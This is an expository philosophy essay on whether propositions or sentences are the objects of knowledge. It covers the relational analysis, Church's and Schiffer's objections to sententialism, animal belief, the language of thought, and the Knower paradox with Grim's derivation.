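# Propositions as the Objects of Knowledge

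## What it means to say that someone knows a proposition

In philosophy, a proposition is what someone says, believes or knows when she says, believes or knows that something is so. On the standard account, the sentence "Ann knows that the bridge is closed" describes a relation between Ann and a proposition, much as "Ann owns the red bicycle" describes a relation between Ann and a bicycle. The verb "knows" expresses the relation, and the clause "that the bridge is closed", which philosophers call a that-clause, stands on this account for the proposition. Philosophers call states such as knowing, believing, hoping and doubting propositional attitudes.

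According to the relational analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* states it, a report of the form "S Vs that p", where V is an attitude verb, is true if and only if "S" designates a person who stands in the relation that V expresses to the proposition that "that p" designates. "Ann knows that the bridge is closed" and "Ann doubts that the bridge is closed" therefore put Ann in different relations to the same proposition, while "Ann knows that the ferry is running" puts her in the knowledge relation to a different proposition. Felappi, in *Propositional Attitude Predicates and ‘That’-Clauses*, splits the analysis into three claims: attitude verbs designate relations; that-clauses are singular terms, meaning expressions that purport to pick out one thing, as proper names do; and that-clauses designate propositions. Philosophers often fail to separate these claims,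 although an argument for one may not support the others.

The idea goes back at least to the third century BC, when the Stoics distinguished words from what the words say and held that only what is said is true or false. Bernard Bolzano argued in 1837 for "sentences in themselves", distinct from both language and mental events, and Gottlob Frege later wrote of "thoughts" that many minds can grasp and that exist whether or not anyone grasps them. G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell at first believed in propositions but grew suspicious of them, partly because of false belief. If Ann wrongly believes that the bridge is open, the relational analysis requires that there be something she believes, but Moore came to feel that the object of her belief does not exist.

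### The jobs of a proposition

In their introduction to a collection of essays on propositions, Murray and Tillman separate the question of what category of thing propositions belong to from the question of what roles they play. Propositions might be sets, properties, types of mental act, or something that can't be reduced to anything more familiar. Philosophers agree far more about the roles than about the category, so most definitions start from the roles.

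A proposition is supposed to be what is primarily true or false, so that a sentence or belief is true because the proposition it expresses is true. It is also supposed to be what a declarative sentence says and what people believe, doubt and know. Two people must be able to believe the same proposition, as when a Spanish speaker who knows no English and an English speaker who knows no Spanish both think that apples are good. Logicians add that propositions entail one another and are necessary, possible or impossible.

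David Lewis warned in 1986 that the conception behind the word "proposition" may be "something of a jumble of conflicting desiderata", in which case nothing could fill all the roles propositions are given. A case about rain shows how what a sentence means might differ from what someone believes. Smith, in London, sees rain through the window and believes that it is raining. Ramirez, waking in Madrid, believes the same sentence because of yesterday's forecast, but the sun is out. Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they do not believe the same thing. Yet "it is raining" seems to have the same meaning wherever it occurs, including inside "in Chicago, it is raining", and that meaning apparently doesn't include a place. The sentence's meaning would then differ from what either man believes. Jeffrey King replies that the weather verb does have a slot for a place, because "somewhere, it is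 raining" means that there is some place at which it is raining. Once the context fills that slot, he argues, the sentence's content can be what the speaker believes. His reply depends on contested claims about the grammar of such verbs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deals with the difficulty by stipulating that propositions are the sharable objects of the attitudes and the primary bearers of truth and falsity. Whether they have any further role is open to dispute. Even this definition excludes some candidates. Ann's own episode of thinking about the bridge cannot be a proposition because Bob cannot share it, and concrete events and facts cannot be propositions because they are never false.

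The word "object" also needs care, because Ann's knowledge is about a bridge, not a proposition. Buchanan and Grzankowski (2019), in *Propositions as Objects of the Attitudes*, mark the difference by calling the proposition the content of the attitude. People do sometimes have attitudes about propositions. When Mary believes that a certain theorem is plausible, for example, the content of her belief is a longer proposition with the theorem as its subject. Not every relation to a proposition is an attitude. A woman standing two feet from a notebook with a French sentence in it is related to the proposition the sentence expresses, but that doesn't give her a belief. On Buchanan and Grzankowski's view, to have an attitude a person must herself represent things as being a certain way.

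### The argument from inference

The main reason for accepting the relational analysis is that it explains why certain plain inferences are valid. Here is one:

1. Ann knows that the bridge is closed.
2. Bob believes everything Ann knows.
3. So Bob believes that the bridge is closed.

Nobody who accepts the first two lines can consistently reject the third. Write K for the knowing relation, B for the believing relation, *a* and *b* for Ann and Bob, and *p* for what the that-clause designates. The inference becomes:

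K(*a*, *p*)
∀*x* (K(*a*, *x*) → B(*b*, *x*))
∴ B(*b*, *p*)

The second line holds for every value of *x*, so it holds for *p*: if Ann knows *p*, Bob believes *p*. The first line adds that Ann does know *p*, and the conclusion follows. The argument needs only the rules of elementary logic that lead from "Ann owns the red bicycle" and "Bob has ridden everything Ann owns" to "Bob has ridden the red bicycle". If "knows that the bridge is closed" and "believes that the bridge is closed" were instead unbroken predicates, like "sneezes", the first line would have the form F(*a*) and the third G(*b*), and neither would contain a term that could replace the variable introduced by "everything" in the second line.

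If the variable ranges over things that Ann can know and Bob can believe, propositions are the obvious candidates. Other inferences connect the same things to truth. For example, if something Barbara asserted is true and nothing John denied is true, then Barbara asserted something that John did not deny. For this inference to be valid, the things people assert and deny must also be the things that can be true.

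The argument from inference is better than the quick argument that Ann and Bob have something in common, which must be a proposition. Two red apples have something in common, since both are red, but it takes further argument to show that there is an extra entity, redness, to which both are related. The argument from inference starts from a premise that already contains the word "everything", rather than from mere resemblance, and we then ask what that word covers.

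This argument assumes, among other things, that the quantifier is objectual, meaning that "everything" ranges over objects of some kind. On the substitutional reading, "Bob believes everything Ann knows" is true when every sentence formed by filling both gaps in "if Ann knows …, then Bob believes …" with the same words is true, so "everything" need not range over objects. Felappi finds this reading hard to sustain. "Olga imagined something Gabriel never thought about" is grammatical, and the something may be that Cicero is smart, but filling the gaps with "that Cicero is smart" produces "Gabriel never thought about that Cicero is smart", which is ungrammatical.

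The argument also assumes that *x* stands for one thing at a time. Michael Jubien suggested that a believer is instead related to several things together. On his view, Hillary, who believes that all dogs bark, is related to the property of being a dog, the property of barking, and the relation that holds when everything with one property has the other. Crawford (2014), in *Propositional or Non-Propositional Attitudes?*, objects that this blocks the inference from "Bill believes everything Hillary does" to the conclusion that Bill believes that all dogs bark. Bill could stand in the believing relation to the same three items and believe instead that all barkers are dogs. Jubien's wording adds that Bill must be related to them "in any specific way" in which Hillary is, but the inference still fails because the premise about Hillary and the conclusion about Bill do not mention ways. Crawford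 can restore the inference by letting *x* range over types of mental act, such as the act of predicating one thing of another. He concedes that a defender of propositions may reply that such an act-type is a proposition under another name. The inference therefore supports a single sharable thing but does not show what kind of thing it is. Nor does it show that the that-clause works like a name, since "Dave loves a girl" supports inferences of the same kind although "a girl" names nobody.

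Ann and Bob's case also assumes that the same things can be both known and believed, because its middle line moves from knowing to believing. Zeno Vendler denied this in 1972. *Zeno Vendler on the Objects of Knowledge and Belief* (1976), which attacks his view, reports him as holding that belief has a picture of reality as its immediate object, while knowledge has reality itself. If so, Bob could not literally believe what Ann knows. A version with "believes" in every line avoids the objection, but it tells us nothing about knowledge.

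A recent challenge concerns the word "everything". Moltmann, in *Towards a Semantics of Special Quantifiers*, a draft of January 2026, points out that "something" fits where ordinary noun phrases do not: "John claims something" is fine, but "John claims a proposition" is odd. She concludes that in such sentences "something" ranges over things like claims, not abstract propositions. This kind of account still needs to explain how one "everything" can go with both "knows" and "believes", since Ann's knowledge and Bob's belief are not obviously the same sort of thing. Felappi defends the relational reading by comparing it with rival treatments of the quantifier. Proponents of those treatments admit that they are incomplete, while the relational reading gets the inferences right with ordinary logic. This makes the relational reading the best explanation available, but does not prove it.

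### Knowing and believing

Knowing is factive, meaning that a person can know that *p* only if *p* is true, or in symbols, K(*a*, *p*) entails *p*. Believing has no such condition. If the bridge turns out to be open, Bob still believed that it was closed, but Ann only thought she knew that it was, however sure she felt. Remembering that *p* also requires *p* to be true. Combustion does not produce phlogiston, the fire-substance of eighteenth-century chemistry, so nobody remembers that it does, though a historian may remember the proposition that it does.

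On the relational analysis, factivity is a property of the knowing relation, not of the proposition known. The proposition that the bridge is closed is the same whether or not the bridge is closed. A person can believe it in either case but can know it only if it is true. The premise "Bob believes everything Ann knows" can therefore be true even if Bob also has many false beliefs, whereas its converse, "Ann knows everything Bob believes", can be true only if all of Bob's beliefs are true.

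Knowledge requires more than truth, since a lucky guess can be true, but what else it requires is a separate and long-running dispute. Most philosophers hold that knowing at least includes believing. If so, Ann believes whatever she knows, which supports the assumption that knowledge and belief have the same objects. Colin Radford offered a counterexample in 1966, which *Knowing That P Without Believing that P* retells. A student called Jean is certain that he knows no English history and feels that he is guessing, but he gives the right year for Queen Elizabeth's death and many other correct answers. Radford thought that Jean knew the date without believing it. The usual response is to deny that this is a clear case of knowledge.

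### Knowing how and knowing a person

English speakers use "know" for more than knowing that something is so. Ann may know how to swim, and she may know Bob. German has *wissen* for knowing that something is so and *kennen* for knowing a person, and French has *savoir* and *connaître*. Even in English, it sounds odd to join these two uses under one verb, as in "Ann knows that the bridge is closed and Bob".

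Knowing a person means being acquainted with them. Someone could know many truths about Bob, from letters or a police file, and not know Bob. The difference matters to the relational analysis because a critic can name the proposition that the bridge is closed "Prop" and object that "Ann knows that the bridge is closed" does not entail "Ann knows Prop". Felappi answers that "know" changes meaning between the two sentences, from having a piece of information to being familiar with a thing. She admits that the usual tests for ambiguity are weak, and relies more on the fact that dictionaries list many meanings of "know" even apart from its use with that-clauses.

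Knowing how is harder to classify. A person can read everything about swimming and still be unable to swim, which suggests that knowing how to swim is an ability and involves no proposition. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, holds that knowing how is knowledge of a special kind of fact. The leading theories explain reports such as "Ann knows where the bridge is" or "Ann knows who built it" as knowledge of facts that answer the question, and he extends this treatment to "how". His account requires propositions that include ways of thinking of things as well as the things themselves. Whichever side is right about swimming, Ann's knowledge about the bridge is knowledge that something is so, and the relational analysis is a claim about that kind of knowledge.

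### What the analysis leaves open

Sentences might serve as the objects of knowledge just as well as propositions. They too are true or false, many people can accept the same one, and the logic of the inference allows *x* to range over them. Sentences are also more familiar than abstract objects, and a sentence written in a notebook or stored in a brain can have effects. Anyone arguing for propositions has to show what goes wrong when sentences replace them.

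"Knows" may not designate a relation at all, even if the inferences suggest that it does. In "Ann weighs sixty kilograms", the verb has an expression on either side, but few people would say that the sentence relates Ann to an object called sixty kilograms. Some philosophers think that attitude reports are more like reports of weight than reports of ownership.

If Ann stands in a relation to a proposition, something must determine which proposition it is. Ann is a physical creature, while a proposition, on most accounts, is abstract, with no location or causal powers. Buchanan and Grzankowski find it mysterious how a relation to such a thing could make a brain state represent a bridge. They instead explain what a state represents by its physical connections with the world, perhaps its causes or its biological function. Two states then have the same proposition as their content if and only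 if they represent the same objects, properties and relations in the same way. Propositions stand to mental states roughly as directions stand to lines. Two lines have the same direction exactly when they are parallel, but we don't suppose that the direction makes them parallel. On this view, the proposition serves to classify Ann's state by what it represents. To explain why her state has that proposition as its content, we would look at Ann, her history and her surroundings, and we could ask the same question about any other physical system that people credit with knowledge.

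## Why sentences seem the wrong objects, and how their defenders reply

Sententialists keep the relational analysis but take the object of knowledge to be a sentence rather than a proposition. On their view, when Ann knows that the bridge is closed, she stands in the knowing relation to the sentence "The bridge is closed". Felappi (2014), in *In Defence of Sententialism*, explains the difference using a contrast from Stephen Schiffer. A sentence belongs to a language and has a content, while a proposition is a content and belongs to no language.

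Sentences have advantages as objects of knowledge. An English sentence is a finite string of characters from a finite set, so we can compare two sentences character by character to tell whether they are the same. We could also list all sentences, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. Logicians use such lists to number every sentence, although the numbering also makes a paradox possible once knowledge is treated as a property of sentences. Nobody has a comparable test for propositions. Philosophers disagree about whether "Lawyers are wealthy" and "Attorneys are wealthy" express one proposition or two, but they are clearly two sentences. Distinguishing them seems useful for describing Jones, who thinks an attorney is a law student and would accept one sentence but reject the other.

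There are more real numbers than finite strings, so there are more truths about real numbers than sentences in any one language. This may not matter for knowledge, since a thinker with a finite brain could hardly know all those truths.

Sententialists also hope to avoid abstract objects, but replacing propositions with sentences helps less than it appears to. If a page contains "Snow is white" twice, it contains two inscriptions of one sentence type. Inscriptions are concrete, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Alonzo Church points out that destroying them would not have taken away Seneca's belief that man is a rational animal. The type would survive their destruction, but it has no location and seems about as abstract as a proposition.

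### Three kinds of sentence

Rudolf Carnap, in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), and W. V. O. Quine, in a 1956 paper, used public sentences, the ones people write and speak, to analyze belief. Quine suggested replacing "Ann believes that the bridge is closed" with "Ann believes true 'The bridge is closed'".

In "On Saying That" (1968), Donald Davidson split "Galileo said that the earth moves" into two utterances by the reporter, "Galileo said that" and "The earth moves". The word "that" refers to the second utterance, as it refers to a cake when a customer points at one and says "I'll have that". The report is true if Galileo once made an utterance that matches the second one in content. This explains why we can't freely swap words after "that", even for words that name the same thing. A reporter who says "the third planet" instead of "the earth" makes a different utterance, so "that" refers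 to something different.

In the 1970s, Jerry Fodor and Hartry Field proposed that the sentences are inside the head. On their hypothesis, the brain works with internal symbols that combine by rules, much as words do. Fodor called this system, which nobody speaks, the language of thought. Ann believes that the bridge is closed when an internal sentence with that meaning functions as a belief, guiding her inferences and actions. If she wanted the bridge closed, the same sentence would function as a desire.

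### Church's translation argument

Church published the best-known objection in 1950, and he aimed it at Carnap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it with a report about Columbus and a version of Carnap's analysis of that report:

E1. Columbus believed that the world is round.

E2. Columbus was disposed to an affirmative response to the English sentence "The world is round".

Columbus knew no English, but Carnap counts E2 as true if he would have affirmed a synonymous sentence in some other language, such as "El mundo es redondo". Church asks the reader to translate both into German:

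G1. Columbus glaubte, dass die Welt rund ist.

G2. Columbus war bereit, den englischen Satz "The world is round" zu bejahen.

The argument then runs:

1. If Carnap's analysis is right, E1 and E2 have the same meaning.
2. G1 has the same meaning as E1, and G2 has the same meaning as E2.
3. So if the analysis is right, G1 and G2 have the same meaning.
4. A German reader who knows no English learns from G1 what Columbus thought about the shape of the world. From G2 she learns only that he would have said yes to some foreign words.
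5. So G1 and G2 differ in meaning, and the analysis is wrong.

Someone might object to the second step by saying that a good translator would put the quoted words into German too. But G2 would then describe "Die Welt ist rund" as an English sentence, which it isn't.

Felappi accepts that the German reader learns different things from G1 and G2, but rejects what Church infers from this. People who know a language can't help understanding its sentences, even inside quotation marks, which is why polite writers prefer "the F word" to quoting the word itself. Suppose two competent English speakers hear "Pierre said: 'La neve è bianca'", and only one of them knows Italian. The report refers to the same Italian sentence for both, and both understand it as a piece of English, but only one learns what Pierre said. A report can therefore convey different things to different hearers without any change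 in what it refers to.

In the Columbus example, she holds that E1 and E2 both refer to an English sentence, which English readers understand as soon as they see it. A German translation can't preserve both the reference and this immediate understanding. G2 still refers to the English sentence, which German readers may not understand, while G1 refers to a German sentence that they do. A sententialist should therefore expect G1 and G2 to convey different things, so the difference is not evidence against sententialism.

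Nathan Salmon objects to such replies that Church was concerned with what the sentences themselves encode, not with what readers can work out from knowing a language. Felappi answers that Church himself brought readers in by appealing to what a sentence conveys to a monolingual speaker. Davidson can reply more simply that a German report refers to the German reporter's own utterance, just as "this very utterance" changes its reference whenever someone translates it. Translating a report therefore never produces anything like G2.

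But Church had a version that needs no German, and he thought it contained the main point. E1 does not follow from E2 by logic alone, because the inference also needs the fact that "The world is round" means in English that the world is round. English could have developed with the meanings of "round" and "square" swapped, and then E2 would have been true of a man who thought the world was square. Carnap replied in a letter that by "English" he meant the language with certain fixed rules of meaning. A language with the two words swapped would not be English in this sense, and the missing fact would be part of the definition of English.

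Church admitted that his objection might then disappear. He added that a person could believe E2 without noticing that E1 follows, but this is hard to reconcile with his own view that a correct analysis can be informative. Carnap's reply still has a drawback. If a sentence includes its rules of meaning, we can no longer tell whether two sentences are the same just by comparing their characters, and the object of belief is already much closer to a proposition. Felappi's reply doesn't remove this difficulty, because it concerns what hearers pick up, not what follows from what.

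### Speakers with no common language

Suppose Ann speaks only English and Lucía speaks only Spanish, and each has read a notice in her own language saying that the bridge is closed. They know the same thing. But if the object of a person's knowledge is a sentence she understands, Ann knows an English sentence and Lucía knows a Spanish one, so they know different things.

The usual reply is that the knower need not understand the sentence. James Higginbotham proposed that to believe a sentence is to have a belief with the same content as the sentence. If the same holds for knowledge, Lucía can stand in the knowing relation to "The bridge is closed" although she couldn't read it, and so can Ann to "El puente está cerrado". The inference from "Bob believes everything Ann knows" is also valid, with the variable ranging over sentences.

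But the sententialist now needs a standard for sameness of content. Under Carnap's standard, two sentences express the same belief if and only if they are intensionally isomorphic. Roughly, this means that they have the same structure and that their matching parts apply to the same things in every possible case. Church rejected this standard in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief* (1954), and Quine doubted that there is any clear fact about when two sentences mean the same.

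Any such standard also threatens the fine distinctions that made sentences attractive. If "Lawyers are wealthy" and "Attorneys are wealthy" match in content, then Jones believes both or neither. Once we can sort sentences by content, a defender of propositions can treat a proposition as what matching sentences share. The sententialist can reply that the matching already explains everything the proposition was meant to explain, so the extra object is unnecessary.

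Church thought that Jones's case had misled people anyway. Benson Mates had pointed out in 1950 that nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy, but some philosophers do doubt it if the second "lawyers" is changed to "attorneys". Synonyms therefore seem not to be interchangeable. Church replied with the example of "fortnight", which German has no single word for and translates as "a period of fourteen days". Mates might say he doubts that whoever believes that something lasted fourteen days believes that it lasted a fortnight, but doesn't doubt that whoever believes that it lasted fourteen days believes that it lasted fourteen days. Translated into German, this says that he both doubts and doesn't doubt the same thing. Church concluded that Mates's doubt must really concern the English word.

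Tyler Burge objected that anyone who understands English knows that the word "attorney" applies to a person if and only if that person is an attorney, so a doubt about the word brings back the doubt about attorneys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method*, a supplement to its entry on Church, defends Church by replying that this step relies on a fact about the word's meaning, which the doubter may not know. That explanation fits Jones, who has the word wrong, better than it fits Mates, who knew what both words meant. The supplement leaves open how someone like Mates could have the doubt about words. If Church is right, cases like Jones's give us no reason to distinguish objects of belief as finely as sentences.

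### One sentence in different mouths

When Ann says "I am a doctor", she speaks truly, but when Bob says the same words, he speaks falsely. If what each of them said were just the English sentence, one thing would be both true and false. Ann knows what she said, but Bob can't know what he said, because it is false. Bob can also say what Ann said with a different sentence, by telling her "You are a doctor".

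Quine's remedy was eternal sentences, whose truth does not depend on who utters them or when. He would replace "I am a doctor" with a sentence containing Ann's full name and a date. But Ann can know that she is a doctor without knowing the date, so the longer sentence seems to contain more than she knows. Another remedy is to pair the sentence with a speaker and a time. The pair has a stable truth value, but it is no longer just a sentence, and Ann's pair differs from Bob's when he tells her "You are a doctor". To explain how they said the same thing, we again have to compare contents.

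Davidson's account does better here, because an utterance already has a speaker and a time. But it has trouble with unspoken knowledge. Ann knew that the bridge was closed before anyone reported it, and she may know something that nobody has ever put into words. In "Ann knows something that nobody has ever said", there is no utterance for "something" to range over. Davidson can answer the first point by saying that the reporter's utterance describes Ann's state, as a ruler measures a table that had its length all along. But then the utterance helps us say what Ann knows and is not itself the thing she knows.

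### Animals and infants

A dog waits at the door because it knows that its owner is outside. A baby reaches behind a cushion for a toy and seems to know that the toy is there. Neither understands a public language, so what they know cannot be a public sentence they understand. Quine replied, as he did about foreign speakers, that the sentence belongs to the person making the report. He was willing to say that a mouse that fears a cat "fears true" a certain English sentence. Fodor argued that because animals and infants reason without a public language, they must reason in some other medium, which he took to be a language of thought.

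Both answers assume that animals have beliefs we can put into words. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, gives reasons to doubt this, but he first presents the case for animal belief. We explain a man's trip to the refrigerator by his desire for a beer and his belief that there is one inside. We explain a dog's behaviour the same way, and humans and dogs are so alike in behaviour and ancestry that it would be remarkable if the explanation were right for one and wrong for the other.

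But suppose Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone in the yard and then digs at the spot. We would naturally say he believes there is a meaty bone buried in the yard. Yet Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the collar bone of a blue whale, and a plastic bone covered in flavoured soy protein would fool him. We would hesitate to credit a person with beliefs about bones if he knew this little about them and could never learn more. The same goes for meat, yards and burying.

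David Armstrong suggested that Fido's belief has an exact content that we don't yet know, and that generations of animal psychologists might discover it. Stich replies that research would not help. Even if it produced a complete list of the shapes, textures and chemical properties that set off Fido's response to bones, we couldn't say that Fido believes an object with those properties is in front of him, because nobody could believe that without knowing some geometry and chemistry. According to Stich, we can say what a creature believes only if its beliefs form a network largely like our own, and Fido's do not.

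Stich concludes that the ordinary concept of belief doesn't determine whether animals like Fido have beliefs. He quotes a version of his young son's verdict: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." Fido's states act like beliefs, but they lack a content that we can specify.

These doubts are as much a problem for defenders of propositions as for sententialists. If no that-clause of ours fits Fido, we can neither quote the sentence he believes nor name the proposition. A propositionalist may say that he believes a proposition for which English has no sentence, but she must then explain which one it is. The problem is worse for knowledge, because a creature can know only what is true, and Stich thinks that a belief without specifiable content has no obvious truth value. The argument from animals therefore counts against the view that knowers must understand the sentences they know,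 but it doesn't show that propositions do better than sentences as Quine uses them.

### Schiffer's objection

Schiffer's objection concerns reports about reports, and it doesn't depend on translation:

1. If sententialism is true, "Pierre believes that snow is white" and "Pierre believes 'Snow is white'" make the same assertion, that Pierre stands in the believing relation to a certain English sentence.
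2. So anyone who knows what the second asserts knows what the first asserts.
3. Zoltan speaks only Hungarian. Someone tells him that Pierre believes the English sentence "Snow is white", so he knows what the second asserts.
4. Zoltan therefore knows that Pierre believes that snow is white.
5. But Zoltan has no idea what Pierre believes, and nobody can know that Pierre believes that snow is white without knowing what Pierre believes.

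Higginbotham tried to avoid the problem by denying that the two reports about Pierre match in content. Felappi thinks this abandons sententialism, whose central claim was that both reports refer to the same sentence and say the same thing about it. She accepts that Zoltan knows that Pierre believes that snow is white, and argues that this is less damaging than Schiffer supposes.

Her first point is that English grammar does not allow a foreign sentence after "that", as in "Pierre believes that la neve è bianca". Anyone who understands an ordinary English report will therefore normally understand the sentence inside it and learn what Pierre believes. Zoltan's predicament can't arise from the reports English speakers actually use. This explains why the principle in step 5 seems so obvious, although Schiffer can insist that it should hold for Zoltan too.

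Felappi then argues that propositions face the same problem. Mary, who knows no particle physics, hears Professor Higgs say that the Standard Model rests on the existence of Higgs's boson. She takes him to be sincere, so she thinks he believes it. Some philosophers, called consumerists, say we can grasp propositions at second hand, through words that other people understand. But if Mary can grasp what Higgs says this way, it is hard to see why Zoltan can't do the same with "Snow is white". If second-hand grasp is impossible, Mary doesn't grasp the proposition that Higgs believes, and the natural report of what she thinks seems to be false.

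A propositionalist could say that Mary's belief at the lecture was only about Higgs's words. On that view, if she later becomes an expert in physics, she must at some point exchange her belief about words for one about bosons. Felappi can find no point that isn't arbitrary, and concludes that Mary probably kept one belief and came to understand it better. This last step is weak, because a change can happen without happening at an exact moment, as when a man goes bald. The rest of the case is stronger, because most of us repeat things we only half understand, and we commonly say we believe them.

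Ludwig (2013), in *Propositions and higher-order attitude attributions*, also argues that propositionalists face Schiffer's problem. On their view, "that snow is white" and "the proposition that 'Snow is white' expresses" pick out the same proposition. Zoltan can know that Pierre believes the proposition that "Snow is white" expresses without knowing what Pierre believes. If only the reference of these phrases mattered, he would know that Pierre believes that snow is white, and propositions would be no improvement on sentences.

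The propositionalist can answer, with Frege, that the two phrases present the same proposition in different ways, and that only the that-clause shows what the proposition is. Felappi reports that Ludwig admits he has no conclusive argument against this answer. But if it is right, the way the clause presents its object, rather than the reference alone, explains what a hearer learns. A sententialist may then say, similarly, that a that-clause presents a sentence to someone who already understands it. Ludwig concludes that that-clauses don't inform us about people's attitudes by referring to propositions, and he doubts that propositions should keep an important place in theories of thought and language.

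Kent Bach raised a further objection based on pronouns. In "Immediately after Pierre realized that Mary was not at home, she arrived", the word "she" refers to Mary. Bach asked how it could do so if the name in the that-clause is merely part of a quoted sentence and doesn't refer to her. Felappi answers with an example from Barbara Partee, "Immediately after Pierre shouted 'Mary is not at home', she arrived". Here the name is actually quoted, and "she" still refers to Mary, apparently because hearing the name is enough to bring her to the listener's attention.

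### Sentences in the head

A language of thought avoids several of these difficulties. Animals could have one, and so could people who share no public language. An internal sentence is a physical thing in a thinker, so it can cause her to turn the car round. If Jones has different internal symbols for "lawyer" and "attorney", we can see why he reasons with one and not the other. Engineers have built programs that store beliefs as sentences, so the idea can at least work in a machine.

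But an internal sentence may carry a belief without being what is believed. A note in Ann's diary carries the information that the bridge is closed, and yet the thing she wrote down is not a pattern of ink. Bob can write down the same thing in shorthand. Fodor, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), described belief in a way that respects this difference. Write *m* for an internal sentence and R for the relation a thinker has to such a sentence when it plays the part of a belief. Then:

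B(*a*, *p*) if and only if there is an *m* such that R(*a*, *m*) and *m* means that *p*

The right-hand side contains both an internal sentence and a proposition. A psychologist might study R to find out how Ann stores and uses her beliefs. Explaining why her internal sentence is about a bridge would require a theory of meaning.

If internal sentences were the objects of knowledge, Ann and Bob could know the same thing only by having the same internal sentence, and it is hard to say what that would require. Physical likeness can't be the requirement, because their brains may use different patterns for the same purpose, or the same pattern for different purposes, just as English and German share the word "gift" but in German it means poison.

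We might instead count Ann's and Bob's sentences as the same if they play the same role, arising from the same experiences and leading to the same conclusions. But what a belief leads to depends on the thinker's other beliefs. If Ann is an engineer, she will infer things from the closure that would never occur to Bob. Stich's Fido is an extreme case of a difference that exists between any two people. If the roles must be exactly the same, hardly anyone ever shares a belief. We could require only similar roles, but we would then need to say how similar, and similarity comes in degrees, while the inference about Ann and Bob needs one and the same *x* in both premises.

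The remaining option is to count two internal sentences as the same when they have the same content. Ann and Bob can then share what they know even if their brains have no symbol in common. But whether they do depends on the content, so a sententialist who takes this option has to say what content is, just as the propositionalist does.

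## The paradox that arises when knowledge is a property of sentences

If the objects of knowledge are sentences, then being known by Ann is a property that some sentences have and others lack. In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed that a few ordinary assumptions about such a property contradict one another in any language that can describe its own sentences. They called this the paradox of the Knower. It grew out of the surprise examination puzzle, in which a teacher announces that there will be an exam next week on a day the pupils can't foresee. *Non-Classical Knowledge* (Jerzak 2017) explains that Kaplan and Montague read the announcement as partly about itself, roughly as "either you will get such an exam, or you can't know the sentence I am now uttering". Later writers used self-reference without the exam.

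### Predicates and operators

A predicate attaches to a name to make a sentence, as "is tall" attaches to "Bob". A knowledge predicate attaches to the name of a sentence. Here ⌜A⌝ is a name of the sentence A, and K⌜A⌝ means "Ann knows the sentence A". An operator attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" and "necessarily" do. If knowledge is expressed by an operator, KA means that Ann knows that A, and nothing in the formula refers to a sentence.

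Logicians usually treat knowledge as an operator, but Jerzak points out that English speakers also describe what people know without stating it. In "John didn't know the first thing he said yesterday", a noun phrase follows the verb, so an operator has no sentence to attach to. "Anything that Sally knows, John knows too" is a general claim, like the earlier "Bob believes everything Ann knows", and no finite list of operator sentences is equivalent to it because Sally may always learn something new. Jerzak concludes that we need a predicate for knowledge.

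This conclusion is open to dispute. Nicolai and Stern describe an alternative in which we generalize with a variable that replaces a whole sentence rather than a name. The claim about Sally and John then means that, for any p, if Sally knows that p, John knows that p. The inference about Ann and Bob is also valid on this reading.

### A sentence about its own negation

The paradox requires a sentence D that is equivalent to "Ann knows the negation of D". One way to get D is to write on a blackboard "Ann knows the negation of the sentence on this blackboard", but a critic might dismiss that as a defective use of English. Kurt Gödel's technique produces D from arithmetic, which is much harder to dismiss.

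Start by giving every expression of the language a number, so that statements about numbers can serve as statements about expressions. Some expressions have a gap in them, such as "x is even". Call the result of putting an expression's own number into its gap the expression's self-application. If "x is even" has the number 50, its self-application is "50 is even". Finding the self-application of an expression is a mechanical calculation, so a language with enough arithmetic can describe it. Now consider this expression:

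Ann knows the negation of the self-application of expression number x.

It has a gap, and it has a number, say 900. Its self-application is:

D: Ann knows the negation of the self-application of expression number 900.

But the self-application of expression number 900 is D itself. So D is true if and only if Ann knows the negation of D. Arithmetic proves this equivalence without using any fact about knowledge. The same construction works for any predicate in place of "Ann knows", a general result that logicians call the diagonal lemma.

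### The derivation

Grim (1988), in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, derives the contradiction from three assumptions. With Ann as the knower, and writing ¬ for "not", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "if and only if", they are:

- Factivity: K⌜A⌝ → A. If Ann knows a sentence, then things are as it describes.
- Known factivity: K⌜K⌜A⌝ → A⌝. Ann knows each instance of factivity.
- Closure: if B follows from A by logic and arithmetic, then K⌜A⌝ → K⌜B⌝.

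The derivation takes seven lines:

1. D ↔ K⌜¬D⌝ (by the construction of D)
2. K⌜¬D⌝ → ¬D (factivity)
3. D → ¬D (from 1 and 2)
4. ¬D (from 3, because a sentence that implies its own negation is false)
5. K⌜K⌜¬D⌝ → ¬D⌝ (known factivity)
6. K⌜¬D⌝ (from 5 by closure, because lines 1 to 4 derive ¬D from line 2 by logic and arithmetic)
7. D (from 1 and 6)

Lines 4 and 7 contradict each other. In words, if D were true, Ann would know not-D, and then not-D would be true. So D is false. But Ann can follow this reasoning too, so she knows not-D, which makes D true.

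Closure is plainly false of real people, and Grim admits that he doesn't know every consequence of what he knows. But he attributes this to his limited powers, and the derivation shows that even an ideal reasoner could not satisfy all three assumptions. Neither could an omniscient God, so Grim concludes that the notion of omniscience is incoherent. Human limits are also a weaker objection to closure than they seem, because the derivation uses closure only once, for an inference short enough for a student to follow. Jerzak adds that the best-known arguments against closure concern small risks of error that add up over many premises, whereas Ann reasons from a single premise.

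Hardly anyone wants to give up factivity, so philosophers have mostly argued about the other two assumptions. Stephen Maitzen rejected closure in 1998. Charles Cross defended it in 2001 and gave reasons to reject known factivity instead, and Gabriel Uzquiano replied in 2004 that closure might be at fault. Rejecting known factivity means holding that Ann can't know "If Ann knows not-D, then not-D", even though it is an instance of a principle that philosophers teach to beginners.

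The three assumptions also look right if K stands for "is true", and they are still inconsistent. The Knower is therefore closely related to the Liar paradox, which involves a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not true.

### Montague's and Thomason's theorems

In 1963 Montague proved a more general result, which Schwarz explains in *What Montague Pointed Out*. A theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic is inconsistent if, for some predicate K, it also contains every instance of K⌜A⌝ → A, contains K⌜A⌝ whenever A is a logical truth, and contains K⌜A⌝ → K⌜B⌝ whenever it proves A → B.

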